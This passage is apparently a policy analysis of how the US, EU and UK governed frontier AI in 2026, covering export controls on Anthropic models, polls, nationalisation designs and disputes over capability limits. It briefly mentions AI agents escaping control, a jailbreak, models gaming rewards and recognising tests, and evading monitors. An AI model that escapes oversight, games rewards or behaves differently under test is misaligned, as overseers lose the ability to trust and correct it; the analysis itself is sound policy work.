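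According to the AI Now Institute, industry has used the idea of an AI arms race with China since the mid-2010s to resist a federal privacy law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Others cite the same rivalry to support subsidies and export controls. Because the rivalry can justify both more and less government involvement, it is of little use in predicting policy without knowing who is citing it and what they want. It also poorly explains the US government's deal to let Nvidia sell certain chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

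### European plans and the June cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Fortune (2026) reports that this confirmed some of Europe's worst fears, because Washington had for the first time effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI.

European governments were already trying to become less dependent before the cut-off. The AI factories dated from 2024 and the gigafactory plan from 2025, and Britain launched its Sovereign AI fund in April 2026. The Commission's technology sovereignty package and Britain's AI hardware plan followed in June, still before the cut-off.

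24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico report, traces the European push to Trump's behaviour over Greenland and trade during the previous year. Public support also predates the cut-off. The Brussels Times' *EU’s edge in AI clouded by gaps in tech and talent* (2026) reports that 82% of Europeans surveyed by Eurobarometer in February and March 2026 wanted to reduce dependence on technology from outside the EU. The cut-off therefore can't have caused these plans, though it may have strengthened them.

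The export controls on Anthropic's models strengthened European rhetoric about AI sovereignty across party lines. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among the politicians who called for AI sovereignty, although they agree on little else. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, wanted a law to favour European technology in public purchasing. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

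European researchers agreed that the cut-off was a warning but disagreed about how to respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to Mythos or Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Dependence gives governments a reason to act, but they could bargain with suppliers as well as build their own models.

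The privacy association IAPP objects to the term "kill switch". It considers the order a disputed safety measure that affected foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and points out that Americans lost the models too. This account of Washington's motives is plausible, but a European hospital would lose its model whatever the motive and could do little about it. The Next Web (2026) reports that the EU had to negotiate over access with the White House, not with Anthropic.

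There is little evidence so far that the cut-off led European governments to spend more. Five days afterwards, in the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026), vice-president Henna Virkkunen pointed to measures the Commission had already adopted. The gigafactory call opened in July with up to €10 billion of public money, half the original plan. The proposed equity fund and the seven-country laboratory came later and may partly be responses to the cut-off. But researchers had promoted a joint laboratory for years, and the fund has no money yet.

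Dependence on foreign suppliers has also shaped policy in the United States. Its largest AI-related subsidy, the CHIPS Act, grew out of worry about relying on chip factories in Taiwan.

### Limits set by cost

Frontier development has become more expensive every year, so cost doesn't explain sudden changes well, but it better explains what governments don't attempt. Before the cut-off, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimated that European developers were 6–12 months behind the leading ones. Electricity also cost much more in Europe than in the United States. Matching the leaders from that position would take far more money than the EU or Britain has offered. Instead, Britain buys small stakes in start-ups and promotes chip design, and the seven-country laboratory plans to look for new methods.

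Governments still have choices within these limits. Britain, for example, shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer for lack of money but revived it ten months later.

Beliefs about future models can also affect spending before any dangerous model exists. Negele and colleagues quote a 2025 speech on the EU budget by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that it now expected this within a year. The new-capabilities explanation may therefore apply to the EU too, through forecasts rather than a shock like Mythos.

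### What the companies asked for

The evidence that lobbying influenced policy is strongest for the details. In the United States, calls from Sacks and industry leaders preceded the cancelled signing in May, and the final order had a shorter review period. In the EU, resistance from France, Germany and Italy, reportedly encouraged by Mistral and Aleph Alpha, preceded the compromise that narrowed the AI Act's heavier duties. In Britain, the copyright dispute helped delay the promised AI bill.

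But the companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI supported the June order, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump shortly before he cancelled the signing. After he later signed it, the industry's super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, began to endorse regulation, according to Transformer. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of new models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk backed the call. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump dismissed such concerns as the work of "negative forces".

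The leading developers publicly asked for a slowdown, and Trump did not agree to one. They may have asked for something different in private, since a company can call for everyone to slow down while hoping that it won't have to. Even so, Trump seems to listen to them selectively.

Political pressure also comes from the administration. Platformer cites reports that Trump officials pushed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. Republican Senator Ted Cruz had long dismissed the risks, but he urged Congress to "address catastrophic risk" after Trump signed the order. Cruz was probably following the president, so his shift is better evidence of the order's effects than of its causes.

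### Public opinion

Americans wanted AI rules well before their government changed course. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. Among Republicans, 79% favoured keeping the rules, yet the Trump administration spent that year removing them.

The table compares polls from the US, the EU and the UK. The three American polls are a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The EU question comes from The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* describes the British survey, which was conducted for the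 Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 | Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | 65% said "too little" |
| US: Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 | Should the federal government have the authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk? | 80% in favour |
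| US: Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| EU: Eurobarometer, February–March 2026 | Usually about 26,000 | Should AI be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints, or have as few restrictions as possible? | 80% regulated, 15% few restrictions |
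| UK: Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, November 2024 | 3,513 | Would laws and regulations make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes |
| UK: same survey | 3,513 | Is it important that government or regulators can halt AI products that pose a risk of serious harm? | Nearly 90% yes |

Large majorities in all three places want governments to control AI, but the policies are very different. In December 2025, a British minister nearly ruled out a general AI bill (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*). A day later, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a poll in which 89% of respondents supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*).

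Such majorities may have little effect partly because AI doesn't yet divide the parties. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better on the issue (Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters who see no difference can't easily reward one party or punish the other. Many also want things that are hard to combine. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, Americans wanted to slow AI development, but most also wanted to develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*).

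The wording of a question affects the size of these majorities. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for oversight, tried eight wordings on 1,007 likely voters in *The AI Safety Majority*, and support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. In the same survey, 57% would ban a local data centre built without AI rules, but only 38% would ban one with safeguards. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) presents the British figure of 72% as support for regulation, but the question was about feeling comfortable.

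Public opinion may explain the Accord better than it explains the June order. Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterm elections, at a meeting that the Associated Press describes as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. In September 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The Accord offered worried voters a promise of safety, but Trump did not change the data-centre policy that many of them were protesting against. On the same day he again backed rapid construction despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

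### The same models, different instruments

Mythos and the escaped agents worried officials in all three places, so the different responses must have other causes. After the escapes, the White House obtained a voluntary agreement, the European Commission demanded information and raised the possibility of recalls, and Britain funded a unit to investigate rogue agents.

Legal powers explain much of the direction each has taken. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it could demand answers, which British officials had no power to do. Existing powers explain how governments reacted in 2026, but not why those powers were so different, because governments also choose which powers to have. Labour, for example, won a large majority in 2024 after promising a law on frontier models and could have passed one.

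Budgets explain less about how each government tests and regulates AI than about what it builds. The United States is the richest of the three, yet its testing centre receives about an eighth as much money as Britain's. Money may matter indirectly in the EU. The EU's own budget is only about 1% of its economy, but its laws apply to a market of 450 million people, so the Commission can achieve more by regulating than by spending.

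Only the United States could take Fable 5 away from users everywhere, and the best explanation is that Anthropic is an American company and has to obey the Commerce Department. The EU can control which models companies sell in Europe, but it can't make an American company keep a model available against the US government's orders.

Yet location doesn't explain why the EU passed a law and Britain didn't, since both depend on American developers. Market size may be part of the reason. A developer that disliked the rules could give up Britain's 69 million potential customers much more easily than the EU's 450 million. British ministers also wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and attract AI companies, and both aims made a binding law less appealing.

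### Forced, merged or mistaken?

Transformer argues that sufficiently capable models force any government to act. Opponents of regulation had the most sympathetic administration they could hope for and direct access to the president, and they still lost. The argument fits the timing in Washington well, but Britain still has no law requiring access to such models, even though its testers saw what Mythos could do, and the EU wrote its law years before Mythos existed. Transformer's argument helps predict that governments will act, but not which action they will choose, which could be anything from a voluntary test to a heavy fine.

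Chen and the AI Now Institute instead argue that the interests of the American state and its AI companies have merged. In January 2026 Chen wrote that the government was using its resources to support investments that prop up the technology, fossil fuel, property and asset-management industries. AI Now sees the supposed race with China as a way for companies to win public support and avoid regulation. Their argument explains the federal land, the export programme and the help with power supplies better than fear of dangerous models does.

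This explanation has more trouble accounting for the campaign against Anthropic. AI Now has a partial answer, because it expected the administration to want companies to serve state interests more closely in return for support. Anthropic resisted on military use, and the Pentagon punished it. But by that reasoning OpenAI, which cooperated, should have had an easier time, yet in June the White House asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 as well. The government and the companies share many interests, but the government can still turn against a company when it considers a model dangerous or the company disobedient.

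The R Street Institute and Sacks consider much of this intervention an avoidable mistake. R Street makes a strong case against the Fable 5 controls. It says the jailbreak technique also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. If officials could tolerate that ability in one model, they didn't have to remove another from the market because of it. The case against the June order is weaker, since a voluntary review of up to 30 days disrupts a developer's business far less than a sudden shutdown.

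Sacks once described fears about AI as the product of a "doomer industrial complex" that wanted to capture regulators. But in June 2026 he compared the Fable 5 jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. If that comparison was accurate, at least one of the fears he had dismissed was justified.

### The best fit for each, and how to test it

In the United States, new capabilities best explain when the government returned to reviewing models. Industry pressure and the argument about China largely explain why the review is voluntary and short. It is less clear why Anthropic received the harshest treatment, since its unusually capable models and its dispute with the Pentagon could each explain it.

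The EU's law and its data centres have different causes. The law grew out of a 2021 proposal, and companies have reason to obey it because the European market is so large. The EU is building data centres mainly because it depends on American technology, but cost keeps the plans modest. Britain set up its testing institute out of early concern about what models could do. Dependence on American companies and goodwill then made ministers reluctant to legislate, and cost led them to favour chips and start-ups.

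Several events could show whether these judgements are right:

- If someone finds a similar jailbreak in a model from xAI or Meta, the Commerce Department's response will help to separate concern about capabilities from hostility to Anthropic. Internal records of the June decision would help too.
- A freely downloadable Chinese model with the hacking ability of Mythos would set two explanations against each other. Concern about dangerous capabilities should lead Washington to tighten its review of American models, whereas rivalry should lead it to loosen the review.
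- The EU's budget for 2028–2034 will show how much independence is worth to its governments. If dependence is really driving policy, they should fund the gigafactories' expansion even at the expense of farm subsidies or regional aid.
- If Congress passes a binding law and Britain soon follows, the wish to stay aligned with Washington probably mattered more than the minister's stated doubts about whether a law would be useful.

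## Could governments take control of frontier development, or jointly limit it?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have its own superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that officials would step in once they understood what the models could do. He expected AI and cloud companies to join the project more or less voluntarily, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, so the government wouldn't have to seize anything. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

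That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that at least matches people at all kinds of intellectual work. The money would go to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon would give the project's orders priority over orders from other customers.

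Congress has not created the programme. In his order launching the Genesis Mission, President Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission relies on companies for general-purpose models. Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed yet. He was right that the security agencies would become closely involved, and the NSA now decides which models fall under the June 2026 review. But the government has mostly tested, bought and restricted models that companies built with private money.

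*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) predicted more generally that light regulation would not last, because governments would get more involved as AI grew in military and economic importance. That prediction has already come true. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if developers built it soon.

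### Who would own the models and decide on release?

There are four main designs for deeper control. Their supporters leave many details open, so the table gives the most likely arrangement for each.

| Design | Owner of the models | Who decides on release | Legal powers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The state | The government | A law, and compensation for shareholders |
| Public-private partnership | The state or the companies, depending on the contract | The government, for models built under the contract | Public money and contracts |
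| Allied partnership led by the US | Member governments and companies together | The members, with the US having the most say | An agreement between governments, and national laws to stop rival training runs |
| Multinational laboratory | The laboratory, on behalf of its member states | A council of those states | A treaty or a consortium under EU law |

An American president probably couldn't nationalise a developer without Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners. Buying OpenAI at the valuation it has been seeking would cost roughly 4% of a year's US output.

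Britain's Parliament faces fewer constraints. In April 2025 it took one day to pass an emergency law giving ministers control of British Steel's operations. It could pass a similar law for DeepMind's London laboratory, but Google would keep the models and computers it holds abroad. The EU's treaties leave rules on property ownership to the member states, so France could nationalise Mistral but the Commission could not.

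The US could model a partnership on its national laboratories. The Department of Energy owns all 17, and contractors run all but one. In a frontier laboratory set up this way, the state would own the models and a company or university would employ the researchers.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out a plan for the US and its allies to develop frontier AI jointly. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check each country's AI rules, and countries that failed could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that the joint project would be more legitimate, and harder to misuse, than one run by a large company or a single state.

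The US government has since moved in the other direction. In 2026 it temporarily cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models and delayed British testers' access to new ones. It therefore seems unlikely to offer even Britain, its closest ally, a share in owning a model.

Belfield's scheme also assumes that frontier training needs huge data centres that inspectors can easily find, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the case for the scheme. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 32,000 H100s for three months, less than 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

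The same figure is encouraging for a multinational laboratory, because the public computing time that the European Future AI Initiative may get would cover at least one training run a year on the scale of a typical Claude model. But the laboratory would also need computing time for experiments and would have to work out for itself the training methods that companies keep secret, and it would have no power to stop others from developing frontier models.

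### The case for central control

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies would probably need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top levels, which are meant to stop attacks by states.

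But agencies can give that help without taking over the company, and a single national project would give attackers one target. Public ownership doesn't guarantee careful handling either, as the July 2026 accident at Britain's AI Security Institute showed.

Central control could also end the race between American companies, which gives each of them a reason to cut corners on safety. None of the three governments has tried to reduce the number of developers. The Pentagon responded to its dispute with Anthropic by signing up more suppliers, and Europe and Britain are paying for new developers to start. A merger at home could also make the race between countries worse. Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures:

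| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful "lock-in", such as lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt to frontier development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt. The only improvement they expect from a national project over light regulation is that fewer people could misuse the models, because fewer would have them.

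Supporters of public control can also argue that an elected government has a better democratic claim than the industry to decide how fast frontier development should go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

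A government that makes decisions about frontier AI still has to make them in a way the public can check, and in 2026 the American government often didn't. It kept its review framework secret and did not explain the letter that took Fable 5 off the market. Fortune described the administration as restricting and selectively releasing models with few rules and little transparency. The EU did not need to own a model to give the public more say through its AI Act, because elected legislators passed the act, anyone can read it and developers can challenge it in court.

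### The case against it

OpenAI says it does not want power concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals. OpenAI would prefer to stay independent, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports its concern about governments. When Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, officials had to find other suppliers and defend their treatment of the company in court. If the state had owned Anthropic, the defense secretary could have ordered it to lift those limits.

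Kalash suggests ways a government could protect the public without taking over a developer. In return for public money or computing power, the government could require the developer to keep critical public services running and to place essential parts of its models with a third party. Those services could then survive the developer's bankruptcy.

A state project might also be slow and struggle to hire. The US testing centre lost two directors within months, and EuroHPC has repeatedly postponed its deadlines for gigafactory bids. Britain's institute has attracted excellent researchers, but it tests models, which is much cheaper than building them. The original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, and Anthropic's five largest compute deals alone would cost more than three times that every year.

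Rivals might respond to a national project by trying to sabotage it or speeding up their own. The US and China are already competing, but they are also talking. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An openly declared race to superintelligence would make that kind of cooperation harder.

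For now, the US government can get most of what it wants from developers without owning them, while the companies' investors and customers cover the costs. That could change if a model became too dangerous to sell. Nobody would then have a commercial reason to keep it running and secure, and the state might be the only possible owner.

### What 22 leaders asked for

Governments could also use their power to slow development. Twenty-two political leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September 2026. Finland and Norway led the effort, and the President of the Republic of Finland published the call. The other countries included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

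The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
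3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The statement uses the word "mandatory" only in its request to companies, which can't impose duties on one another. The leaders did not promise to pass laws themselves. The Straits Times notes in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that they also did not call outright for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

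The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). No signatory country is home to a leading frontier developer. Only eight of the EU's 27 national governments signed, although Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also did. Two days earlier, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

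In September 2025, campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. By early December, governments were still far from such an agreement.

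### The companies' own proposals

Some heads of the leading developers have gone further than the 22 leaders in wanting to slow development. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published detailed calls for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

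On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the plan did not define that milestone or name anyone to verify it.

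Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if people no longer understood what it was doing. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify how to enforce the limits or what governments would do.

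Amodei, who published his second essay the same day, gave governments a clearer role. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises his proposals for a US law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider his approach too weak and have a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently.

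### A dispute about the yardstick

OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

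A limit based on perplexity would account for improvements that come from using chips more efficiently, which a compute threshold misses. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity much better than compute alone.

On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and explained why loss makes a poor limit. Developers measure it after pre-training. Much of the recent progress has come later, from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and leaves the pre-training loss unchanged. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI:

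| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan also warns that once the measure became a limit, developers could manipulate it and would rely even more on reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pre-training showed less misaligned behaviour, but Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests.

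The figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but OpenAI proposed combining it with other measurements. Pachocki also admits that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Kaplan instead proposes benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors in each company. He would also delay a company's own use of a new model to build the next one. Kaplan's approach would capture more of what matters, but it would be harder to turn into a single limit that everyone could check.

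### Who would enforce a limit?

Companies can slow down alone for a short time. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models to work on safety, and Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A company would lose more from a longer slowdown, and it would want proof that its competitors were slowing down too. OpenAI's loss figures come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can currently verify them.

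An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law. The US government could solve this with the Defense Production Act, which lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. It sponsored such an agreement for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

China is the harder problem. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and wants stricter export controls to increase that lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in tests, yet many Americans believe that China is about to catch up. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit.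 Qian's reasoning is persuasive because Amodei puts no number on his condition. A verified agreement with China would avoid this problem, but the US and Chinese governments have got only as far as a hotline.

### What Europe and Britain could do alone

The EU could make a capability limit a condition of sale. The AI Office can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a systemic risk, although a fixed cap on capability would probably need a new law. But an American developer could still use a model barred from the EU to build its next one in the United States, so a European limit would not slow the research that worries Pachocki and Amodei most.

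Europe's strongest means of slowing frontier development is its control over ASML's exports. The Dutch government, which signed the September statement, licenses exports of the company's most advanced machines. Without new machines, chipmakers could not expand production as planned, and over several years the resulting chip shortage would affect AI developers everywhere. It would also affect Europe's own gigafactories, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American components that ASML needs, so threatening to restrict exports may be more useful than restricting them.

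Britain has one of the world's leading AI laboratories, Google DeepMind. If Parliament adopted the proposals of Liam Byrne's committee, a regulator could pause high-risk training in Britain. But Google could move DeepMind's work elsewhere, so Britain would risk losing the laboratory without reducing the danger.

Britain could probably contribute more by checking whether others keep an agreement. Few public bodies can test frontier models as well as its AI Security Institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international deal, and the G20 includes the US and China, neither of which signed the September statement. But the institute's access to American models still depends on the companies and the White House, so Britain can't promise other countries that it will be able to check compliance.
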